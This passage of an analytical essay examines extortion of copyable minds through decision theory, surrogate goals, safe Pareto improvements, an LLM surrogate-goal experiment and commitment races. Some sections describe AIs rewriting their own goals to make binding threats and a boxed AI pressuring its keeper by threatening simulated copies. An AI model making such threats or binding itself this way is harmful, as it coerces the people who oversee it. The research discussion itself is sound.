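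Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box. Judged before the prediction is made, a policy of taking it almost always saves $100 and kills you once in 10²⁴ cases, so it is worse only if you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks this calculation is irrelevant to someone who can see the bomb. The treasurer is in a similar position if she knows that a program will start torturing a copy at midnight unless she pays.

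MacAskill suggests judging dispositions and acts separately, each by its own effects. On this view, it can be right to become someone who refuses blackmail but wrong to refuse once blackmailed. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog takes the same view in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). He argues that if a predictor in effect rewards people for making unwise decisions, those people will do better, but this doesn't make their decisions wise.

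The critics also doubt that the theory gives definite answers. Applying it requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give, which is like working out what would follow if 6,288 plus 1,048 were not 7,336. There is no agreed way to do this. It also isn't always clear whether two machines are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none. It might be computing something different, or its makers might write numbers differently. He also points out that a predictor could do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning, for instance by knowing that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another.

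These are serious problems for a general theory of rational choice, but they matter less when an attacker has the victim's file. The copy starts from the same stored state and runs on the same software as she does, so he isn't relying on generalisations about treasurers. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks the theory gives no verdict in almost every case, makes an exception for exact simulations.

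### What defenders say in reply

Abram Demski, a researcher who defends a closely related theory, answered the bomb case in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how people get into it, and that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before anyone knew which situation they would face. By that standard, the policy of taking the left box does very well, and the person who burns to death is extraordinarily unlucky.

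MacAskill objects that this standard would make people ignore what they have learned. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus, judging by your earlier probabilities would seem to mean choosing avocado. Demski replies that a policy can respond to new information. Even by your earlier probabilities, choosing whichever filling you turn out to prefer is better than always choosing avocado. His standard leads to unusual choices only when something else, such as a blackmailer's prediction, depends on how you would respond to the information. This answers the sandwich objection, but it doesn't give the person facing the bomb a reason to judge her choice by probabilities that no longer describe her situation.

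Defenders have a stronger reply if the attacker predicts the victim's choice by simulating her. She may then be the simulation, in which case refusing has an ordinary causal benefit, because it makes him give up before he threatens the real person. Bentham's Bulldog answers first that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the victim knows she isn't the simulation. He adds that even if she were, she would have no selfish reason to care about the real person. The treasurer can't rely on the first answer, because a thief's test copy is an emulation just as she is. The second answer is correct only for a copy that cares about nobody but itself.

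This can make refusing the better choice for a less selfish treasurer, even on causal grounds. Suppose the attacker shows his message to *N* test copies, deletes them whatever they answer, and threatens the original only if all of them pay. The treasurer expects every other instance of her to pay, and she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the *N* + 1 readers. If she is a test copy, refusing saves the original 100. If she is the original, refusing leaves her 300 worse off, because she loses 400 instead of 100. Refusing is therefore better if 100*N* > 300, which requires at least four test copies. Running more tests may make the attacker surer of his prediction, but it also strengthens her reason to refuse.

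Without such a simulation, refusing is harder to justify. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) argues that the two sides disagree only about people who have had no chance to commit themselves. Someone might face blackmail without having thought about it before, or a blackmailer might threaten an AI as soon as its makers switch it on. According to the essay, refusing makes sense for them only if one accepts a surprising metaphysical claim, such as that other branches of reality exist in which refusing prevents the blackmail, that refusing changes the past, or that the victim may be an abstract computation on which the blackmailer's decision depends. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory requires no particular doctrine about possible worlds or free will, but the essay disputes this. It describes such claims as plausible and says defenders of refusing should argue for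 them openly.

The same essay mentions a more modest alternative called commitment theory, in which people resolve now that in any future situation they will do what they would have wanted to commit themselves to doing. Refusing blackmail then means keeping an earlier resolution, and nobody has to claim that refusing is the best act when the threat arrives. This seems the most promising way to narrow the dispute, because it keeps most of the practical advice while dropping the claim that Schwarz finds insane. However, it offers little guidance to people who never made the resolution.

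A copy starts with whatever commitments its snapshot contains. If the treasurer resolved to refuse threats before her last backup, a copy started from that backup has the same resolution from the moment it wakes, but a copy the thief starts from an archive that predates the resolution does not.

### The older debate about nuclear deterrence

Philosophers had much the same argument during the Cold War. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka considered situations in which someone can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating after an attack would kill innocent people and do no good. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form the intention to do something wrong. But a rational and good person who knows that retaliation would be wrong can't sincerely intend it, so she might have to corrupt herself on purpose to deter an attack.

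The treasurer has a similar difficulty if she agrees with Schwarz. She can't become a refuser just by deciding to, because she foresees that she will find good reason to pay when a threat comes. She would have to change her character or give up the power to pay.

Schwarz suggests pride as one such change. Even a causal reasoner will refuse a blackmailer if she is so proud that submitting would feel worse to her than what he threatens. But her pride has to grow with the threat. The treasurer's aversion to giving in must exceed 300 when one copy is at stake and 399,900 when a thousand are, so she would have to be willing to let a thousand people suffer to avoid a humiliation.

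David Gauthier rejected Kavka's separation of intentions from acts. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if adopting a deterrent policy is rational, because the lower risk of attack outweighs the harm of having to retaliate, then carrying it out is rational too, even after deterrence has failed. In his view, a fully rational agent judges her policies first and acts on that judgement. The case for refusing blackmail is essentially the same argument, expressed with mathematical functions.

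Gauthier later changed his mind about failed threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves one better off than never having adopted it. Keeping a promise often passes this test, because the other person has already done something valuable in return, but retaliating after deterrence has failed does not. Yudkowsky and Soares list this article among the forerunners of their theory, but its test would often reject the refusals their theory recommends. If the treasurer faces only one attacker in her life and he threatens her despite her policy, she loses 400 by refusing and would have lost only 100 if her policy had been to pay, so refusing fails the test. If her policy has already saved her nine payments of 100, she is still better off for having adopted it, and refusing passes.

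The treasurer's policy is easier to defend than nuclear retaliation in one respect, because a government that retaliates kills people itself, whereas she only declines to pay and the attacker does the torturing. But if the copy is another person, her policy still leaves it to suffer so that others will be safer. A copy of her at least remembers choosing that policy, but a stranger whom the attacker tortures to pressure her never agreed to it.

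### Telling a threat from an offer

To refuse threats, the treasurer has to recognise them, and for that she needs to know what would have happened without the other party. Her options alone aren't enough, because "pay 100 or suffer 400" could describe an extortionist's demand or a surgeon's fee for an operation she needs. If the extortionist had never contacted her, she would have lost nothing, but without the surgeon she would have suffered 400. A threat makes her worse off than some baseline whatever she does, while an offer gives her the chance to be better off than that baseline.

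The right baseline isn't obvious. Suppose a company has stored her backups free of charge for years and now says it will delete them unless she pays. This is a threat compared with yesterday, but an ordinary price compared with having no dealings with the company. In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and then offers to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick thought that when these two baselines differ, we should use the one the victim prefers, so the slave owner is making a threat.

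This matches most people's sense of when someone is being coerced, but it doesn't tell the treasurer whether refusing will deter anyone. To find that out, she should ask whether the other party would still do the harm if he were sure she would never pay. The storage company would delete her files anyway, because keeping them costs it money, so refusing on principle would gain her nothing. An extortionist who only wants money would have no reason to torture anyone if he were sure she would never pay, so refusing could deter him.

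This question isn't enough by itself, because it would also make ordinary haggling a threat. Suppose a seller says he will walk away unless he gets 100, but would accept 60. He wouldn't walk away if he knew she would never pay 100. But if he does, she only goes without a deal, which leaves her no worse off than if they had never dealt with each other. She could therefore apply her policy only to people who would leave her worse off than if they had never dealt with her, and who would do so only because they hope she will pay.

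But this rule gives her too little protection if she runs on someone else's hardware. Without the machine's owner she would not be running at all, so if he says he will switch her off unless she obeys, he is only saying he will end their dealings, which by this baseline is an offer. To call it a threat, she has to claim that she is entitled to go on running, and he may disagree. If both refuse threats as a policy but use different baselines, each may see the other's demands as threats, and neither will give way.

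Someone who tortures copies for pleasure and then offers to stop for 100 is a harder case. Most people would call this extortion, and by Nozick's rule it is a threat. But if he would have tortured them anyway, refusing to pay deters nothing. The treasurer does better to pay him 100 than to let a copy suffer a harm of 400, provided he does stop. Functional decision theory also recommends paying, because his cruelty doesn't depend on a prediction of what she will do.

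But extortionists would then have a reason to pose as sadists, or to become sadists. Suppose *n* people would torture a copy of her whatever her policy was, and *k* more would do it only because they expected her to pay them to stop. She loses 100(*n* + *k*) if she pays everyone and 400*n* if she refuses everyone, so she should refuse if *k* is more than three times *n*. Whether someone counts toward *n* or *k* depends on why he started, and how much he enjoys it now is poor evidence of that. A man who cultivated a taste for cruelty because he expected somebody to pay him to stop counts toward *k*, even if he now really enjoys it.

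She could also pay much less. If a sadist would give up his pleasure for 5, a fixed price of 5 is enough to make him stop, and it leaves the others little profit once they have paid for computing time and risked arrest. He will claim that his pleasure is worth far more, so she can only set a price and refuse to go above it. If she sets it too low, some copies will suffer who would have been spared at a higher price.

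## The case for giving attackers a harmless target

If the treasurer refuses every threat and an attacker goes ahead anyway, a copy suffers. To make this failure harmless, people who doubt that refusal will always deter attackers have proposed that she adopt a surrogate goal. This is an added goal that she protects as strongly as her real interests, even though thwarting it does her no harm. An attacker could then gain just as much by threatening the surrogate goal, and nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat.

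According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Baumann imagines that Alice fears someone will threaten to kill her unless she hands over money. She makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, because the sphere would horrify her, but if she refuses and he makes it, she is unhurt.

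Suppose the treasurer hands her decisions to a software agent, which she has built to object to wasted computing time as strongly as to the torture of a copy of her. An attacker threatens to torture a copy unless the agent approves a payment. If the attacker instead threatens to run the same machines for the same number of hours on pointless arithmetic, the agent is exactly as likely to pay.

### Safe Pareto improvements

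A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) ask when people can be certain of such an improvement without predicting how their representatives will bargain.

In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to send its army to claim it. If both send armies, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one claims the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only their leaders, not their armies, but to treat clashing claims as if they were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choices with the same payoffs, so they should bargain as before. But if both claim the desert, each country really gets 1 instead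 of −3. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise either could profit by sending its army.

Write *G* for the original game and *G*′ for the altered one, Π for the outcome that the representatives reach in a game, and *u* for what an outcome is worth to each of the people they represent. Then *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) with certainty, for every one of those people.

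Oesterheld and Conitzer count a change as a Pareto improvement even if it makes no difference to anyone, and call an improvement strict if someone may gain. Their proof for the desert example assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

In the treasurer's case, suppose the payment is worth 100 to the attacker and computing time costs him 10, whether he uses it for torture or arithmetic.

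| Outcome | Worth to the treasurer if he threatens torture | Worth to the treasurer if he threatens waste | What her agent acts on in either case | Worth to the attacker in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | −100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| The agent refuses and he carries out the threat | −400 | 0 | −400 | −10 |

If the agent pays half the time, the treasurer loses 250 on average when the threat is torture and 50 when it is waste. The attacker makes 45 either way. The improvement is safe because neither the treasurer nor the attacker does worse with the surrogate, however often the agent pays.

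Other schemes also keep the bargaining and replace only its worst outcome. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes "renegotiation", in which two programs bargain as usual but switch to an outcome better for both if they fail to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that simulate a war after a failed negotiation and accept the result. That may be a poor choice where copyable minds exist, because a simulation detailed enough to contain conscious soldiers would make them suffer.

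Baumann also suggests choosing a surrogate whose violation would be good. The treasurer's agent could be built to dread a copy of her enjoying a pleasant simulated life. An attacker would then threaten to make a copy happy, and might do it if the agent refused. Baumann thinks this variant seems particularly brittle. The agent might also try to stop copies from being happy when nobody had made a threat, so he proposes a dormant goal, which the agent cares about only when someone violates it to carry out a threat. The agent then has to recognise threats, which are difficult to tell from offers.

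### Getting the attacker to switch

The attacker will threaten the surrogate only if he believes the agent cares about it. Baumann points out that once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has a reason to keep quiet, because telling people invites them to threaten her with one. He therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it.

An attacker who only watches an agent can learn little about whether it keeps a promise to pay as often under threats of waste as under threats of torture. If the agent refuses one threat of waste, it might have refused a torture threat too. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that are easier to check, such as a promise never to take a certain action, where anyone observing the game can detect a breach. But an attacker who has stolen a copy of the agent can send both threats to thousands of fresh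 runs and compare how often it pays. Being copyable therefore helps the victim here, provided that the stolen copy already has the surrogate goal.

The attacker must also lose the same amount by carrying out either threat. Torture may carry risks for him that arithmetic doesn't, such as prison. Suppose that he always carries out his threat if the treasurer doesn't pay, and that he loses 30 by torturing, counting the risk of prison, but only 10 by wasting the computing time. Threatening torture is then profitable only if she pays more than 23% of the time, while threatening waste is profitable if she pays more than 9% of the time. If she pays 15% of the time, he would have left her alone before she adopted the surrogate. Now he threatens her, and she loses 15 on average.

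Baumann also wants to avoid making threats less attractive, because attackers might then punish people for adopting the surrogate, and they would aim the punishment at something their victims really care about. He therefore recommends a surrogate that becomes more or less expensive to threaten as the cost of the real threat rises or falls. Wasted computing time works better than platinum, since the price of computing affects both threats equally.

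The treasurer could correct for the risk of prison by making her agent dread only a waste of 30. But some attackers live where nobody would prosecute them, so torture costs them only 10 and they would keep threatening it. Setting the figure at 10 would match their costs, but it would make threats cheaper for attackers who do risk prison. She can't tell which kind she will face. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann) treats this kind of private information as a key obstacle, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models an attacker who alone knows what each threat would cost him.

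If both threats would use up the same amount of the attacker's resources, he has no reason to prefer the harmless one and might threaten torture out of habit. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the harmless threat use slightly less. If torture would use up 10 units and the harmless threat 9, and her agent treats the two as equally bad, he saves 1 unit by choosing the harmless threat whenever the agent refuses. Side payments could also give him a larger share of the gain. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) finds that, in randomly generated games, these improvements exist substantially more often when players can pay each other. But paying extortionists to choose a kinder threat would also give more people a reason to become extortionists.

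Finally, the agent must give in to the harmless threat as often as it would to the threat of torture. If it refuses more often because it knows nobody will suffer, the attacker will go back to threatening torture.

### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to two kinds of threat in the same way. The surrogate goal in their tests was to prevent a threatener from burning his own money.

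They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an entry in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model, acting for the victim, has to give in or refuse.

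Some models at first seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, since an agent that refuses everything already treats all threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore told the models to yield to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones, and took the resulting behaviour as the standard to match. They compared four methods of adding the surrogate goal:

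- A single prompt explains surrogate goals, gives examples of which threats count, and tells the model to treat money burned as if the threatener had spent it on harming the user.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer money-burning threats as it would answer the corresponding ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a text contains a money-burning threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten text. Each step is a separate conversation, so the model that responds never learns that the original threat was harmless.
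- A variant of the three-step procedure uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, in April 2024. Fine-tuning it to respond used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing, and fine-tuning it to rewrite used 71 and 30.

For each scenario, they sampled 20 answers to estimate how often a model gave in. They then took the difference between the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change and to the ordinary threat before it, squared it, and averaged the result over the scenarios. Two samples of 20 can differ by chance alone. If a model gives in to both threats exactly half the time, the expected squared difference is 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. They subtracted an estimate of this noise, so their results could be slightly negative when the true difference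 was close to zero. A true value of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about three percentage points.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The ranking was consistent across models, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure gave usable answers for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on GPT-4's.

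They also wrote 1,216 scenarios to test whether a model would start protecting banknotes when nobody was threatening anyone. Some of these involved fires that "threaten" a house full of cash. The table gives their approximate figures for how much each method changed the probability that a model acted to save the money.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
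|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and generally didn't make models more likely to give in to pointless ones. They also had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt was less reliable on all of these. With this prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on some tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but the similarly capable GPT-4 did not score much worse. The prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness, and made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether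 it agreed with statements about values and personality. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The result for the three-step procedure is probably the most likely to carry over, because it depends mostly on how the procedure works. If a model detects every surrogate threat and rewrites it correctly as an ordinary threat, its response has to match its response to an ordinary threat, and newer models should be better at both detecting and rewriting. The poor result for the single prompt is less likely to carry over, since newer models may follow such an unusual instruction more accurately. But the contrast between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 suggests that general ability isn't the only factor, and the Center on Long-Term Risk still finds current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

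The experiment had no attackers, so it didn't test whether attackers would switch to burning money. The victim could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a real victim might fight a smear campaign with advertisements of her own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. They suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with each kind of threat.

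### When the treasurer still loses

Even with a surrogate goal, the treasurer pays as often as before, and the attacker can use the money to threaten others. The theory shows that she does better than if the same agent faced torture threats, but not that she does better than with some entirely different policy. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Oesterheld with identifying this "justification gap".

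The obvious alternative to a surrogate is to refuse every threat. Suppose ten attackers a year threaten the treasurer's agent with wasted computing time, and the agent pays half of them, so the treasurer loses 500. If she had no surrogate and refused every threat, she would lose 400 if one attacker tortured a copy anyway and 800 if two did. So the surrogate is better in this example only if at least two attackers would torture a copy anyway.

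She could also combine the two policies by refusing torture threats and threats of waste alike. Then if an attacker goes ahead with a threat of waste, no copy suffers. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying tougher measures, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate. The combination seems better than either policy alone, but an attacker who knows he won't be paid has little reason to care which threat the agent would prefer, and if he wants the copy to suffer, running pointless arithmetic instead won't satisfy him.

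An attacker who only wants money may also ignore the surrogate, or threaten both torture and wasted computing time to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate that can grow without limit, so that the attacker can threaten to waste more computing time instead of adding torture. A single threat to torture the copy could also put pressure on the treasurer's family and colleagues, who care about the copy but don't mind wasted computing time unless they have adopted the same surrogate.

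If the attacker wrongly thinks the surrogate is a trick, he will threaten torture as before. Baumann argues that this is no worse than having no surrogate, because the agent still cares about the original goal and responds to the threat as it always did.

### Whether an existing mind could adopt a surrogate

So far the treasurer has relied on a software agent built for the purpose. If she had to decide for herself, she would need to dread pointless arithmetic as much as the torture of a copy, and a mind that knows what pain is like may be unable to do that sincerely. Baumann agrees that humans may find it hard to change their goals in this way. As the closest human example, he tentatively offers the strong reaction some people have to flag burning, which does no material damage to the country.

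The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an agent doesn't need to change its preferences broadly, as long as it concedes to the harmless threat as often as to the real one. But when an attacker threatens only to waste his own electricity, refusing costs the treasurer nothing and paying costs her 100. If she judges each act by its effects, she will refuse. The attacker can foresee this and will threaten torture instead. She has the same difficulty as Kavka's would-be retaliator, except that she must sincerely intend to give in when she has no reason to. She therefore still has to commit herself, even with a surrogate goal.

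Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objects that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its goals again. Once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect herself with a second surrogate, or to get rid of the first so that nobody can use it to threaten her. Baumann replies that she could also come to care about keeping her new goals. He adds that an agent that always follows the best policy wouldn't need to change its goals, because it would act as if it cared about the spheres anyway.

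An emulation could borrow the three-step procedure. When someone threatens to waste computing time, the company could start a run from the treasurer's snapshot, show it a message threatening to torture a copy, and follow its decision. The run would respond as she would to a real torture threat, because it would believe it had received one. The company would have to keep the scheme secret from her or use a snapshot from before she learned of it, since otherwise the run would suspect that the threat was harmless. The company would also have to deceive and frighten a mind each time it received such a threat, and an attacker could make it do so again by sending another message.

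## Whether refusal deters an attacker who can copy and simulate

Refusing every threat works as a policy only if it makes enough attackers give up, and that depends on what a threat costs them. Suppose someone is deciding whether to threaten to torture a copy of the treasurer. Let *q* be the chance that she yields, *G* his gain if she does, *k* the cost of making the threat and *e* the cost of carrying it out. If he always carries it out when she refuses, threatening her pays on average when

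*qG* > *k* + (1 − *q*)*e*,

which is the same as *q* > (*k* + *e*)/(*G* + *e*). If the payment is worth $1 million to him, the threat costs $10 and the torture takes $100 of computing time, the threshold is about 0.011%. To deter him, she has to yield to fewer than one such threat in 9,000.

A kidnapper of biological people needs a much larger share of families to pay. If a kidnapping costs him the equivalent of $100,000 in preparation and risk, and killing the hostage when a family refuses adds another $200,000 in risk, a $1 million ransom is profitable only if more than a quarter of families pay. He stops making money once three quarters of them refuse, whereas someone who can torture copies for $100 still makes money when almost everybody refuses.

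The treasurer's own firmness may not protect her either, because the attacker may know nothing about her. Suppose one treasurer in 1,000 always pays and the other 999 never do. If he can't tell them apart, *q* is 0.1% for each, nine times the threshold, so he threatens all 1,000. He spends about $110,000, collects $1 million from the one who pays, and tortures a copy of each of the others.

### Testing the victim on copies

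An attacker who has her file can try the threat on her copies first. If she never yields, she should want him to, because the tests can keep him from spending $110 on a threat that would gain him nothing.

The number of tests he needs depends on how many people he thinks never yield. If he thinks half never do, and the rest are spread evenly over every yield rate from 0 to 100%, then after 94 refusals in a row his estimate of *q* falls just below 0.011% and he should leave her alone. At ten cents a test, he has spent $9.40. But if he doubts that anyone is perfectly firm and considers every yield rate equally likely, he needs about 9,100 refusals, which would cost $910. Threatening her without running the tests would cost him less. So testing protects firm people only if it is very cheap or attackers already believe that such people exist.

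Testing is much worse for someone slightly less firm. A treasurer who yields to one threat in 1,000 has probably never yielded and may believe she never would. But an attacker can test threats on her copies to find the wording most likely to work on her.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyse games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what she will do before he moves. They prove that if simulation is subsidised, so that he gains by simulating whatever it reveals, he always simulates and she in effect moves first, choosing a policy that he sees and then gives his best reply to. This favours the treasurer, since the attacker's best reply to a policy of refusal is to make no threat.

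Without simulation, the contest between the attacker and his target has two stable outcomes. In one, she would refuse, so he doesn't threaten her. In the other, he threatens her and she gives in. If simulation is subsidised, so that he gains from running a test whatever it shows, the second outcome is no longer stable, and he can end up worse off for being able to test her. If a test takes any extra money or effort, the second outcome remains stable. He has no reason to run one if he is sure that she will give in, and she does better to give in if he is going to threaten her whatever her policy is. His search for persuasive wordings may supply the subsidy, since he would then be running copies of her anyway.

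The result assumes that simulation is perfectly reliable, but a simulation run from an old snapshot is not. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) mentions other models in which spying gives only a probabilistic signal, or its chance of success depends on how much the spy pays. A more serious limitation is that Kovařík and colleagues assume the simulating player always makes his best reply to what he learns, so he never carries out a threat at a loss to himself. They acknowledge that this narrows the result. It excludes extortionists who would carry out a threat even at a loss, the attackers the treasurer has most reason to fear.

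A firm refuser could publish her file to show every attacker that threatening her is pointless, but doing so would also expose her secrets. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people could start a business that earns each of them 100, and one would keep her share in a password-protected account. If her partner can easily simulate her, he can learn the password and take the money. She foresees this and won't go into business with him, so both are worse off. The treasurer's published file would give away her passwords too. Attackers might not trust the file anyway, since she could publish somebody else's or change her mind afterwards.

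The treasurer may also resolve to refuse too late. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a case called "retro blackmail", in which a researcher uses a stolen copy of an AI's original source code to predict whether the AI would give in to blackmail with a virus. The AI knows this and could still rewrite itself before he decides. If it reasons causally, it sees no point in doing so, because his prediction depends on the code he already has. The treasurer faces the same problem if she makes her resolution after the theft. A functional reasoner would refuse anyway, because she expects the copy to reason as she does.

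The testing harms the treasurer's copies. Each one reads a threat of torture and has to decide what to do, and then the attacker deletes it. If a test takes five subjective minutes, 94 tests add up to almost eight hours of fear, and 9,100 tests to about a month. A treasurer who yields at once spares her copies most of this, because the attacker can stop testing. If she counts each test as a loss of 0.5, on the scale where the payment is a loss of 100, 200 tests are as bad for her as paying once.

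### Attackers who commit first

Refusal in simulated tests deters an attacker only if he acts on the results. He could instead write a program that threatens every treasurer whose file he can steal and tortures a copy of each one who refuses, then lock himself out so that he can't stop it. Once the threat arrives, a victim who considers only the consequences will pay.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by consequences are both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect them to work, and they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. Such agents therefore want to commit themselves as early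 as possible, often before they have thought enough to do it wisely. Committing early here means committing before learning what the other has done, and it wins only if the other learns of the commitment in time. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels without looking, they crash.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs independently rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they differ slightly on what a fair bargain is. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives a simpler case. Two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one has changed its goals so that it would hate to get less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80, but if both have done so, they get nothing.

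The attacker has an advantage in this race because torture costs him little. If he ignores refusals and meets a treasurer who always refuses, he loses $110, while she loses four times what paying would have cost her. One victim who pays covers his losses from about 9,000 who refuse.

But the commitment brings him extra money only from people who would refuse an ordinary attacker and pay a committed one. People who pay every attacker would have paid him anyway, and each person who never pays costs him $110. If almost everyone belonged to one of these two groups, the commitment would lose him money. He has to guess how many people would pay only a committed attacker before he writes the program, though at these prices even a very small number would make the commitment profitable.

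Kokotajlo argues that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous might commit itself rashly, because the pressure to commit starts before it has had time to become wise about such things. He also argues that the rarity of such fights among humans may not carry over to AIs, since an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human. He isn't certain the problem is big. It may be smaller for emulated people if nobody understands a copied brain well enough to rewrite its motives, though emulated people could still use a program like the attacker's.

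A commitment influences the treasurer only if she believes in it. Readers of Armstrong's story about the boxed AI discussed a puzzle this raises. Suppose the AI offers to let its keeper inspect its code to show him that it is bound to carry out its threat. He would be better off if it couldn't bind itself, so it is unclear why he should look. One answer is that it may already have bound itself to torture the copies of anyone who refuses to look. But if he hasn't looked, he has no more reason to believe this than to believe that it gives up on people who refuse.

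The treasurer's company could make this a rule by filtering out threats before she reads them. An attacker who knew about the filter would gain nothing by committing himself to torturing her copies, since she would never learn of the commitment. The filter should still send the messages to someone who cannot approve payments, because they may be the first sign that her file has been stolen. The filter would not stop a program that is already running.

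*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent can escape the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating them. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the scheme might stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Refusing to simulate the other side does protect an agent from being bullied into a bad commitment, but two agents that both refuse can still make conflicting commitments that end in disaster.

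### Reputation, mistakes and cruelty

An attacker who hasn't bound himself to carry out his threat may still torture a copy after a refusal, so that other people take him seriously. Suppose he plans to threaten another 1,000 people for $1 million each. The torture costs him $100, so it is worthwhile if it raises each person's chance of yielding by more than one in ten million. One refusal will therefore hardly discourage him.

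For this to work, his later victims have to know what he did and connect it to him. He could sign all his messages with the same cryptographic key, which would link them without revealing his name, but it would also help the police connect his crimes. Proving to later victims that the torture was real would be as hard as proving it to the treasurer. He would also gain nothing from notoriety if people refused even the most notorious torturers.

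Miller and colleagues argue that reputation matters less among agents that can rewrite themselves. An AI that has broken its word can visibly change its goals so that it would hate to do so again, and others may then trust it. It therefore has less to lose by lying, and others have less reason to trust it just because it cares about its reputation. An AI that makes threats may not need a record of cruelty to be believed, because it could openly give itself a desire to carry them out. A victim's record also matters less, since an AI that has refused a hundred threats may have rewritten itself since, and an AI can make itself a poor target at once by publicly adopting a strong aversion to giving in.

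Some attackers will threaten a firm refuser by mistake, perhaps because their copy of her is out of date. The accuracy threshold discussed earlier determines how often this can happen before refusing becomes the worse policy. An attacker who has not bound himself can save $100 by giving up when he learns of his mistake, but if a program is going to torture the copy anyway, the mistake causes harm. Yudkowsky and Soares would still have the victim refuse. If she never pays, *every* threat she gets from an attacker who only wants money is a mistake, so making an exception for mistakes would ruin the policy.

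For an attacker who enjoys cruelty, *e* is negative. Suppose he values torturing a copy at $50 more than the computing time costs. If the treasurer never yields, the left side of the inequality is zero and the right side is 10 − 50 = −40, so the threat is still worth making. He could save $10 by skipping the threat and torturing the copy without telling anyone. No policy of hers can deter him, so stopping him requires keeping him away from the file or making him fear punishment.

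### When both sides can simulate

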